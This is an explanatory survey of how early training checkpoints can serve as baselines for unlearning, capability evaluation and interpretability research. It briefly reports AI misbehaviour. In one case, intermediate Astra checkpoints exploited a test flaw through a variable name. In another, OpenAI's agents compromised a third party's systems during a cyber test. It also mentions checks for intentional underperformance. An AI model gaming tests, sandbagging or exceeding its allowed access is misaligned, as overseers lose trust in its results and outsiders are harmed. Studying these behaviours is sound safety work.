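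### Text that looks forgotten and then returns

Like fine-tuning, ordinary pretraining can sometimes bring out knowledge a checkpoint seemed to lack, even when the model isn't shown the text again. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied passages that the open models Pythia-1B and Amber-7B had encountered only once. They left out repetitive passages, which are easy to memorize. At each checkpoint they gave the model the first 32 tokens of a passage, let it write the next 64, and counted how many tokens had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn its version into the original.

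Most passages never became memorized. Among the few that did, some looked unmemorized at step 10,000, when the model's output was more than 50 edits away from the original. At some point in the next 10,000 steps, the output came within 10 edits. Duan and colleagues call this latent memorization. They suggest that the passage was in the weights all along, and that later training happened to change the weights in a way that let the model reproduce it.

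To test this, they added a little random noise to the weights at step 10,000, made 200 noisy copies, and kept the best attempt at each passage. The copies reproduced many of the latent passages. They did not reproduce passages that the model had encountered but never memorized, or passages that it had not yet encountered. The second control shows that 200 tries with random noise cannot produce text the model has never trained on. Sampling 200 answers from the unaltered model did not recover the latent passages, so repeated sampling from a checkpoint is not enough to prove that it lacks a text.

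It is less certain that the model was trained on these passages only once. The researchers used deduplicated data and reran the analysis without any passage that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with another. But the examples they print include an automated message from an Ubuntu help channel and a blog's legal disclaimer, the sort of text that appears in many places with small changes. Training on later variants could have refreshed the memory. The experiment with noise is stronger evidence because it does not depend on later training.

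The model's loss on the latent passages was much lower than on the passages it had not memorized. A developer who has the documents to be forgotten can therefore compare the checkpoint's loss on them with its loss on similar documents from later in the training order. A clearly lower loss on the documents to be forgotten would mean that the checkpoint holds something from them, even if it cannot recite them.

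### Fine-tuning can teach as well as reveal

Suppose researchers fine-tune a checkpoint on questions about virology and its score rises from 25% to 60%. The checkpoint may have known the answers, or the training may have taught them. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that both cases can begin with the same score and both improve with more data. They propose measuring how much the model had to absorb from the training examples. With n examples, their measure is

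EDL = (sum of the losses on each example just before training on it) − n × (final loss on new examples)

The first term adds up how surprising the examples were as they arrived, and the second subtracts the surprise that remains after training. A hypothetical case shows how the measure separates missing knowledge from a failure to express it. Two models start by guessing among four options, which gives a loss of 2 bits per question. Both end at 0.2 bits after 1,000 examples, but one gets there after ten examples while the other improves steadily throughout.

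| Examples so far | Loss if the ability was already there | Loss if training has to teach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 10 | 0.2 bits | 1.98 bits |
| 500 | 0.2 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.2 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Total absorbed (EDL) | about 18 bits | about 900 bits |

The starting and final scores are identical, but the second model took in about fifty times as much. Donoway and colleagues warn that the first few examples also teach the answer format, which makes the loss fall quickly whether or not the model knows the subject. They recommend counting the loss only on the answer. Their paper is theoretical and relies on simplified examples of this kind. The measure also depends on the training settings, so comparisons are fair only between checkpoints that received the same fine-tuning.

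For single facts, the speed of learning gives similar information. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 800 medical terms and their catalogue numbers, such as ataxia (HP:0001251). Before fine-tuning, the model gave the right number for 2.8% of the terms. They also sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of it if at least one answer was right. A model is very unlikely to guess a seven-digit number by luck, but the same rule would be useless for multiple choice, where 50 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer.

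The model learned the terms with latent knowledge in an average of 2.9 passes through the data, and the others in 11.4. After adjusting for how often the terms and numbers appeared in the medical literature, the model was about 2.6 times as likely to learn a term with latent knowledge at any given moment as one without it. The number of disease annotations for a term, a rough measure of how well documented it is, had an effect almost as large. Fast learning therefore suggests earlier knowledge but doesn't prove it, since some facts may be easier to learn.

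Fine-tuning can also destroy knowledge. In a second experiment, with gene terms, the model got 43 terms right at the start but got 24 of them wrong at some point during training. This loss was much more common among terms that were not in the training set. So a researcher who fine-tunes a checkpoint to find out what it knows may erase some of that knowledge.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

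In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tune a model without teaching it the answers to the test. They collect facts that don't help in guessing one another and split them at random into a training set T and a test set V. They unlearn both sets, fine-tune the unlearned model on T alone, and test it on V. The fine-tuning gets the model to try to answer again. Because T has no information about V, a high score on V must come from knowledge that was already in the weights.

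The experiments used four collections of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge questions split by subject, a reduced version of WMDP, and birth years of invented people. For each collection, T had 628 questions and V had 157. The experiments applied three unlearning methods to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. One trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly while still predicting other text well, another disrupts its activations on hazardous text, and the third trains it on wrong answers. Unlearning used plain statements of the facts, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions.

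Deeb and Roger measure the result as

recovery rate = V score of the unlearned model after training on T ÷ V score of the original model after the same training

The recovery rate was above 88% whenever unlearning had left the model's other abilities mostly intact. This slightly overstates the recovery, because a model that knows nothing would still have a rate above zero by guessing. If the original model scored 70%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the way from chance to the original score. Most of the knowledge was still there by either measure.

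Two further experiments show that training on T recovers birth years a model still stores but does not teach it the ones in V. In the first, they fine-tuned a model that had never encountered the invented birth years on T and tested it on V. Its best score across many training settings was 31.2%. This is roughly what guessing would produce, given that they kept only the best result and that the standard error on 157 questions is 3.5 points. In the second, they taught a model the birth years while training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them while training only the second half. The unlearning could not change the first half, so the facts had to remain there. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell to 32%, and training on T brought it back to 92%.

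A high score on V is strong evidence that the knowledge was present, but Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a low score is weaker evidence that it was absent. If an unlearning method had suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, restoring the facts in T might not restore those in V.

### Applying the test to an early checkpoint

Deeb and Roger also give a strict definition of absent knowledge. A question might have two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The weights contain no information about which is right if training would have produced the same weights, apart from randomness, had the other answer been true. A checkpoint saved before training reached any document that bears on the question meets this definition. No test of the model can give as strong a guarantee, but developers who train on shuffled web text can rarely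 establish that no relevant document came earlier. When they can't, they have to test the checkpoint.

No one appears to have run the held-out-fact test on an early pretraining checkpoint. It would involve choosing independent facts that the finished model knows, fine-tuning the checkpoint on some of them, and testing it on the rest. The result would be harder to interpret than with an unlearned model. Unlearning suppresses many facts together, so training on some of them can restore the others. In an early checkpoint, nothing has suppressed the facts. Before fine-tuning, it may fail because it cannot handle the question format or because it holds each fact only weakly. Fine-tuning on some of the facts would fix only the first problem.

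Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's results on gene terms suggest how much a test like this could miss. They trained a model on 400 terms and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong. Only 22 of these ever became right, almost all among the 40 for which the model had shown latent knowledge. So at least 18 of those 40 never became right, even though one answer in 50 had been right before training. For an early checkpoint, researchers should record the probability of every right answer before and after fine-tuning, not just the score.

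The test would also need several controls.

1. Facts that the checkpoint cannot know, such as invented ones in the same format, show how far the score rises from learning the format and from picking the best training settings. For biology, a filtered model of the same size would be a better comparison, because it also shows how much an ignorant model can work out from general science.
2. Facts that the checkpoint does hold show whether the test can find weak knowledge. Researchers could plant some by continuing pretraining for a short while on passages about invented things, as Chang and colleagues did. If the test missed the planted facts, a low score on the real ones would mean little.
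3. The finished model should go through the same fine-tuning and the same test, which gives the score to expect when the knowledge is present.
4. Researchers should choose the training settings on a separate set of facts. If they choose them by the score on V, they will overstate what the checkpoint knows.

The small number of questions also limits what the test can detect. With 157 test questions, a model could know about 9% of the answers and score only two standard errors above chance. If researchers rotated the sets so that each of Deeb and Roger's 785 WMDP questions served once as a test question, that share would fall to about 4%. But some of those questions are about cyber attacks, so a test of biology alone would have fewer.

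A commenter on Roger's own account of the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, raised a different objection. Removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a hole of exactly that shape, and a few facts about the books might be enough for the model to fill in the rest. Researchers would then mistakenly conclude from the test that the knowledge was still there. Roger replied that if a hole is so easy to fill, an attacker could probably fill it too. The reply is convincing for safety, where the concern is how easily someone can get the knowledge out of the model. It is less convincing for an ignorance baseline, which researchers use to learn what the checkpoint held before they touched it.

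### Why skills are harder to test than facts

The held-out test works only if learning one item does not help with another. That is easy to arrange for invented birth years but much harder for real subjects. To get independent questions from WMDP, Deeb and Roger dropped the chemistry part and cut the 3,260 biology and cyber questions to 785. They removed questions that depended on the same information or tested a skill, such as working out what code would print. Most of the excluded questions could probably have been kept.

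The overlap is unavoidable with a skill. Someone who learns to trace one program gets better at tracing the next, so programming exercises can't be divided into a set that teaches the skill and another that only reveals it. Sun and Dredze's MNLI result has this ambiguity because their training and test sentences, though different, all called for the same kind of judgement.

Roger suggests that researchers can treat many skills as collections of facts. For example, a model that didn't know Python's syntax could not write Python code. This approach would help with the parts of laboratory work that consist of specific details, such as which strain or reagent a method requires. It would help less with working out why an experiment failed, which draws on a general understanding of biology that developers usually want a model to keep.

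How much training a model needs to learn a skill is more informative than its final score. Researchers could train an early checkpoint and a filtered model on the same examples and compare how quickly each improves. If the checkpoint needed far fewer examples, it probably had part of the skill already. But it might instead just learn faster in general, so the comparison is weak evidence unless the two models learn an unrelated skill equally quickly.

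## Can earlier checkpoints serve as baselines for capability evaluations?

A capability evaluation usually produces one score for one finished model. If a developer gives the same test to checkpoints from throughout training, the scores can show when the model gained a capability and which stage of training produced it. They can also help show whether a jump came from leaked test questions. These inferences require scores from early and late in training to be comparable, which is often not the case.

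### What a series of scores can show

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) estimates when simple capabilities, such as continuing a repeated sequence, emerge during the training of the Pythia models. It defines emergence as the first training step at which the right answer is the model's most probable next token. Since only some steps have a checkpoint, the estimate is the midpoint between the first checkpoint that succeeds and the one before it. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the estimate can be off by up to 500 steps.

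The study used ten training runs at each model size. Larger models acquired capabilities earlier on average, but the same capability emerged at different points in different runs. The point observed in one run may therefore not hold for another run with the same recipe, and developers of the largest models have only one run to examine. Models can also lose capabilities during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) mentions that late in training, the 70-million-parameter Pythia model loses some of its ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

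To find which training stage produced a capability, evaluators can test the model at the end of each stage and compare the scores. If reinforcement learning raises a score on writing software exploits from 20 to 60, the gain appeared during that stage, but the same reinforcement learning might have added nothing to a model that had learned less about software in pretraining. Later checkpoints are also not always stronger. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic notes that some checkpoints did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on cyber or autonomy tests.

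Leaked questions are harder to detect, because a sudden jump can also occur when the model starts getting many questions right at about the same time. Evaluators need a second set of questions of the same kind, written after the developer collected the training data. In this made-up example, the public questions may have leaked:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
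| Public questions | 42 | 57 | +15 |
| New questions | 38 | 42 | +4 |

The new questions seem slightly harder, but this affects both checkpoints, so the difference roughly cancels out when we compare the changes. The remaining 11 points are probably due to the leak.

OpenAI made a similar check on a finished model. ExploitBench asks a model to exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, a JavaScript engine, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), memory may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, recalled a different one by its catalogue number, and used that. OpenAI then built a test from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory cannot explain the whole improvement.

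Testing intermediate checkpoints can also expose a flaw in the test. One of OpenAI's biology tests gave the model five candidate proteins without telling it that exactly one would bind to the target. Some intermediate checkpoints of Astra inferred this from a variable whose name contained "single_true". A model that knows there is one right answer can get 20% by picking at random. The finished Astra scored 0%, so its score did not reveal the problem. OpenAI found the flaw by reading transcripts and retired the test partly because of it.

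### Early base models and finished assistants

The main obstacle to using an early checkpoint as a baseline is that it is a base model, without the post-training that made the finished model an assistant. If it responds to a question with more questions, it gets no credit, even if it has learned the answer.

The finished model can also score too low because it refuses to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes this problem in its tests on known biological weapons. Anthropic took several of the scores from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacked the safeguards against harmful requests, but even that snapshot occasionally refused.

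Another approach is to leave out the questions the model refuses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported scores corrected this way. The correction is fair only if the refused questions are no harder than the rest. A model that refuses 30 questions out of 100 and answers 42 of the other 70 correctly has a corrected score of 60%. If it could have answered only 9 of the 30 correctly, its true score is 51%.

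The comparison is even harder on tests in which a model works through a long task with software tools. On one of Anthropic's tests of AI research, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) as with the standard one. An early base model could hardly use either scaffold, so most of the gap between it and a later model on such a test might have nothing to do with what they know.

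### A worked example of equal elicitation

One remedy is to fine-tune both models in the same way before comparing them. Suppose the final model scores 70 and the early checkpoint scores 30 with the same prompt. Evaluators then fine-tune each on the same practice questions and test them again.

| | Early checkpoint | Final model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| After the same fine-tuning | 58 | 74 | 16 |
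| Gain from fine-tuning | 28 | 4 | |

The 40-point gap measures how much better the final model performs than the checkpoint with prompting alone. It reflects both what the model learned after the checkpoint and its greater ability to understand the request and answer in the right form.

The final model still led by 16 points after the fine-tuning, and that gap is the better estimate of what later training added to the underlying capability.

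A little fine-tuning can reproduce the other 24 points of advantage. The early checkpoint may already have had the ability without expressing it, or it may have learned the ability from the practice questions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, cites evidence that fine-tuning improves capabilities mainly by strengthening existing circuits. That favours the first explanation but doesn't establish it for a particular test. A test on held-out facts, or the same fine-tuning applied to a filtered model, would be more informative.

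The 16-point gap could be too small or too large. If errors in the answer key make 76 the highest realistic score, the final model has almost no room to improve, and the gap is too small. The gap is too large if the learning rate suits the final model better than the earlier checkpoint. Letting evaluators choose the learning rate separately for each model, with the same number of attempts, would be fairer than using identical settings.

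A developer worried about theft of the early checkpoint, for example, should look at its score of 58 after fine-tuning rather than at the gap, because a thief could fine-tune it too. An evaluator who recorded only the score of 30 before fine-tuning would greatly underestimate that risk.

### Snell and colleagues' emergence law

Fine-tuning can reveal progress that a plain test misses. On some tasks, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, and then start to improve. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict that scale by fine-tuning only models that still scored at chance.

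They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA V1, a series of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and four tasks:

- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects
- GSM8K, school mathematics problems
- CommonsenseQA, multiple-choice questions that require common sense
- CoLA, judging whether a sentence is grammatical

With a few worked examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints did no better than chance, except for three that passed the threshold on GSM8K but scored below 3%. The two larger models rose above chance on every task by the end of training. Snell and colleagues fitted their law to the smallest model and checked it on the larger ones.

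They measured a model's progress by its pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token. At the same loss, models of different sizes did about equally well on a task, both before and after fine-tuning. This means that checkpoints from one run can stand in for a whole family of separately trained models, which would cost far more. They describe the score as

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

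Here L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance and A is how steeply the score rises. E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. Loss falls during training, so a higher E means the capability appears earlier, in a weaker model.

Fine-tuning on a task raised E, and more fine-tuning data raised it further. The emergence law describes this shift for D training examples:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

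The researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints on different amounts of data and fitted k, α and C together with A and B. To predict when a model would succeed without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of worked examples in the prompt.

With made-up values of k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.75, and natural logarithms, E is 2.18 for 5,000 training examples, 2.06 for 500 and 1.83 for the five examples in a prompt. A checkpoint with a loss of 2.1 would beat chance after training on 5,000 examples but not on 500. The law predicts that the model will beat chance from the prompt alone once its loss falls to 1.83.

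For all four tasks, the prediction fell within 0.1 nats of the true point, which was the researchers' criterion for success. A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and a drop of 0.1 nats means the model gives the right next token about 10% more probability on average.

Snell and colleagues tested how far ahead the method works by repeating it without the later checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model. They compared the compute used to train the most advanced checkpoint they still needed with the compute used to train the first model that performed above chance.

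| Task | How far ahead (ratio of training computation) |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | 3.9× |
| CoLA | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9× |

The GSM8K figure is slightly generous because it counts the earliest successful prediction, even though a later one narrowly failed. All four figures are much smaller than the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI had reported for tasks on which models already did better than chance.

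The researchers also tried the method on APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16%. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no model that large to test. The predicted point was 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, yet reaching it would take more than four times as many parameters. For large models, an error of 0.1 nats could therefore change the predicted model size substantially.

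Part of the improvement after fine-tuning can come from simply learning which answers are common. On GSM8K, for example, a model can score 2.6% by always giving the most common answer in the training set. Snell and colleagues also leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or makes it develop that ability sooner.

### Later work on forecasting

No later study appears to test the emergence law itself on newer models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the law alongside methods that predict scores from pretraining loss, but adds no new test. The Pythia result on repeated runs suggests that chance may affect when a single ability emerges. If so, a law fitted to one run cannot predict exactly when that ability will emerge in another. This should matter less for benchmarks with many questions, because abilities that emerge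 early partly offset those that emerge late.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* addresses the related problem of detecting, during a training run, that a capability is about to appear. The method passed three blind tests. The warning sign appears about 84% of the way to emergence, so a capability that emerges at step 100,000 would show it at around step 84,000. Nobody knows why the fraction is 84%, or whether it is the same for other capabilities and model designs. The method also needs a known precursor, something that develops in the model before the capability does. Induction heads, the attention circuits that help a model continue a pattern, have a known precursor, but most of the capabilities that worry developers don't.

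### What developers do with snapshots

Anthropic and OpenAI both test unfinished models for dangerous capabilities. According to their published accounts, they use the results mainly to estimate the most a model can do and to decide on precautions, rather than to establish what a model without the relevant knowledge would score.

For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested several snapshots with safety training, several helpful-only ones and the final release candidate. To be cautious, it counted every snapshot's scores in its assessment. Anthropic also had another model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for refusals and intentional underperformance. Some of the transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, according to Anthropic's description of the sample, which is quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier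 Alignment*.

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports the highest score from any snapshot on each automated test of chemical and biological capabilities. This makes the company less likely to miss a capability, but it also inflates the reported score. If four snapshots are equally able, the highest of their four scores will on average be about one standard error too high. Outsiders also cannot tell from a single maximum how the scores changed during training.

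Trials with human participants take longer, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview. It compared automated test scores to argue that this snapshot was about as capable as the released model in the relevant areas. The snapshot is useful for these trials because it resembles the final model, whereas an ignorance baseline has to differ from it.

Results during training can also affect how a developer handles a model. Early signs that Mythos Preview would be very capable led Anthropic, for the first time, to hold a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use. Anthropic says that its risk assessments inform decisions about whether and how to continue training.

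In August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

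Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The evaluation was only part of the reason. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the two-week pause as a response to a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents compromised a third party's systems while taking a cyber test. After further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical level. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. The company does not describe returning to an earlier checkpoint.

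Neither company gives a fixed interval for these tests. Anthropic describes testing multiple snapshots "throughout the training process". Internal release is the clearest trigger for testing in both companies' accounts, since OpenAI now also requires a model to pass alignment evaluations before staff can use it.

### Proposals that go further

With more access, outside evaluators could make the equal-elicitation comparison themselves. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should be able to fine-tune models to look for dormant capabilities, and receive information about training data and internal test results. At the time, outside auditors of leading models could mostly just send prompts and read the answers. OpenAI has since given SecureBio pre-release checkpoints of Astra, including a helpful-only one, and turned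 off its production safety classifiers for the capability tests. OpenAI's account does not mention any fine-tuning by SecureBio.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* proposes that developers build a library of training runs in which the model cannot acquire a given capability, either because the data lack what the capability requires or because the model's design prevents it. Evaluators could use these runs to measure how often a warning method gives a false alarm. Developers could in principle build such a library at any scale, but each run would add to the cost of training.

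Comparing an early checkpoint with the final one after giving both the same fine-tuning would not require a new pretraining run. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes making this comparison for a dangerous capability.

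## How stable are a model's internal representations between checkpoints?

Unlearning methods that use an early checkpoint's activations or weights, such as those of EleutherAI and of Rezaei and colleagues, assume that the checkpoint and the final model represent information in compatible ways. If the same values encode different information in the two models, copying or subtracting them could damage knowledge the developer wanted to keep without removing the target knowledge.

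### A rotation that changes every number

A layer's activations for a token are a list of numbers, which researchers treat as a vector in a space with one dimension for each number. The smaller Pythia models have hundreds of dimensions per layer. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "this noun is plural". Many researchers think models represent features as directions in this space, so that the further a vector extends along a feature's direction, the more strongly that feature is present.

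Suppose a model has only two dimensions and two features, "about viruses" and "plural". Early in training, the virus feature points right and the plural feature points up. By the end of training, the whole space has rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise, so the virus feature points up and the plural feature points left.

| Token | Virus feature | Plural feature | Early activations | Final activations |
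|---|---|---|---|---|
| "viruses" | 3 | 1 | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| "virus" | 3 | 0 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| "tables" | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

The early and final activations contain the same information, although they look completely different. The distance between "viruses" and "tables" is 3 in both models, and if the next layer's weights were rotated in the same way, the model's output would not change. Yet the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is 0 between the early and final vectors for every token.

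A developer who ignored the rotation could easily remove the wrong feature. Setting the horizontal coordinate to zero erases the virus feature from the early model, but in the final model it erases the plural feature and leaves the virus feature untouched. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compare real models' features before and after fine-tuning, and warn that the whole representation could rotate without any important difference between the models.

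### Comparing whole layers with SVCCA

Researchers therefore need a measure of similarity that ignores rotation. One of the best known is singular vector canonical correlation analysis, which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues proposed in *SVCCA* (2017). It compares two networks using each neuron's recorded responses to the same inputs.

1. Singular value decomposition finds the directions along which each network's activations vary most. Raghu and colleagues keep enough of them to explain 99% of the variance, because the rest are mostly noise.
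2. Canonical correlation analysis pairs directions from one network with directions from the other so that their values across the inputs correlate as strongly as possible.

The similarity score is the average correlation over the k pairs:

similarity = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) ÷ k

In the virus example, SVCCA would match the early model's horizontal axis to the final model's vertical axis and give a score of 1.

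A year later, *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) used the method to follow a language model through training. Saphra and Lopez trained a two-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, for 50 passes through 227 million tokens of Wikipedia. After each pass, they compared its activations with those of separate networks trained to predict a property of the next word, such as its part of speech or the article it came from. In the recurrent layers, the language model most resembled the part-of-speech network. Its similarity to the network that predicted the article was the lowest and took longest to settle. Saphra and Lopez concluded that the model learned parts of speech earlier than topics.

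A second language model had the same design and training data but different starting weights. Its similarity to the first never rose above about 0.64. Both models trained on the same text and presumably learned much the same things, so a score well below 1 does not show that one model lacks the other's knowledge.

A high score also doesn't mean that two checkpoints contain the same knowledge. If 5 out of 500 pairs of directions went from perfect correlation to none, the average would fall only from 1 to 0.99. A difference that small could easily come from knowledge of a narrow subject, such as one family of viruses.

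### Crosscoders

Researchers have to match individual features to find out what has changed between checkpoints. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries in a learned dictionary of features. But if researchers train one for each checkpoint, every dictionary has its own entries in its own order, and matching them is error-prone. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for several layers or models at once.

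For checkpoints, let a_c(x) be the activations of checkpoint c on text x. The crosscoder first combines the activations of all the checkpoints into one list of feature strengths, f(x):

f(x) = σ( Σ_c E_c · a_c(x) + b )

E_c is a matrix of encoder weights for checkpoint c, b is a constant vector, and σ sets negative or weak values to zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from these shared strengths, using a separate decoder matrix D_c and constant b_c:

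â_c(x) = D_c · f(x) + b_c

Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

loss = Σ_c ‖a_c(x) − â_c(x)‖² + λ · Σ_c Σ_i Ω( f_i(x) · ‖D_c,i‖ )

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty that encourages the crosscoder to use few features at a time. In Lindsey and colleagues' version, Ω leaves the value in brackets unchanged, while other versions use functions that penalize large values less.

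The vector D_c,i gives the direction of feature i at checkpoint c, and its length, the decoder norm, indicates how strongly that checkpoint represents the feature. Because each checkpoint has its own decoder, a feature can change direction and still count as the same feature, provided it is active on the same text. In the virus example, a crosscoder could learn a single virus feature that points right in the early model and up in the final one.

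### Two phases of feature formation

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied crosscoders to 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. The study covered a middle layer in each of two models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Its dictionaries had up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and up to 32,768 for the larger.

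Some features existed in the random starting weights. These dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and reached full strength at different times after that. Once formed, most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

Simple features tended to appear first. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help continue a repeated pattern, or that respond to a particular context, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features from the smaller model. The ratings correlated at 0.31 with when each feature peaked, so complexity explains only a small part of the timing.

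The loss falls quickly before step 1,000, even though few new features have formed. Ge and colleagues think the model is mainly learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Its predictions soon match those frequencies, and its loss approaches the lowest value possible using those statistics alone. They call this period the statistical learning phase and the one after it the feature learning phase.

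Changes in direction matter most for choosing a reference. Around step 1,000, most features rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. They then rotated more slowly, and their final directions still resembled those just after this turn. Comparing a later model's activations number by number with those of a Pythia checkpoint from before step 1,000 would therefore be misleading, even for features that both models have. A later checkpoint is easier to compare but has had more time to learn the target knowledge. Researchers can try to correct the mismatch by fitting a map between the two checkpoints.

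Ge and colleagues found the same two phases in two more Pythia-160M runs with different random seeds and in a GPT-2 model from Stanford. They could not check the open models OLMo or BLOOM because neither had public checkpoints from early enough in training. Features may turn at a different step in models with other training recipes.

### Information that the output does not yet show

A model's readout, the weights that turn its final activations into a score for every possible next token, also changes early in training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found that Pythia's readout reorganizes between about steps 512 and 1,600, a window that includes the turn in feature directions.

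One study tested whether Pythia-6.9B could choose a verb that agreed with its subject. At step 512, the model's choices were still at chance, but a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on its final activations, could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural. The model had this information but could not yet use it in its output, so testing its answers alone would have suggested that the information was missing.

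In another experiment, He and colleagues kept an early checkpoint's activations and replaced its readout with the final model's. Given "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 ranked "is" above "are", but the final readout reversed that order. Accuracy on the full test set rose from 80.0% to 92.5%. But when they first rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The best overall alignment between two checkpoints can therefore lose a distinction that a particular task depends on.

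These problems occur mostly early in training. Once the readout has reorganized, each checkpoint's activations work best with its own readout or a neighbouring checkpoint's. The timing also depends on training settings. In models with 31 million parameters, a higher learning rate for the readout closed the gap sooner and barely changed the final loss. A researcher who wants to use a very early checkpoint should therefore test it with probes as well as questions. However, the probes used by He and colleagues only distinguish between two alternatives, so they do not show that a model could answer an open question about the subject.

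### Dating when a feature affects performance

A model can represent a feature without using it for a given task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, developed a measure of when a feature begins to matter. They gave models the start of a sentence and compared the probabilities of a verb that agrees with the subject and one that doesn't:

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb)

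The feature's indirect effect, IE, is m with the feature set to zero minus m with the feature left alone. A positive value means that the feature helps the model choose the right verb. The Relative Indirect Effect, RelIE, is a checkpoint's share of the total effect across the checkpoints under comparison:

RelIE of checkpoint c = |IE_c| ÷ Σ |IE|

This made-up example has two checkpoints.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
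|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong verb, normally | 50%, 40% | 60%, 20% |
| Right and wrong verb, without the feature | 45%, 45% | 40%, 40% |
| IE | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| RelIE | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The feature helps at both checkpoints, but about five times as much at the later one. Bayazit and colleagues estimated each effect from gradients, which takes much less computation than removing thousands of features one at a time.

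They picked checkpoints where accuracy or activations had changed sharply and trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on two or three of these checkpoints at a time.

| Model | Training tokens at the chosen checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM 1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

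Pythia's accuracy rose from near 50% at 128 million training tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then levelled off. But the features behind its answers kept changing, as their relative indirect effect (RelIE) scores show.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
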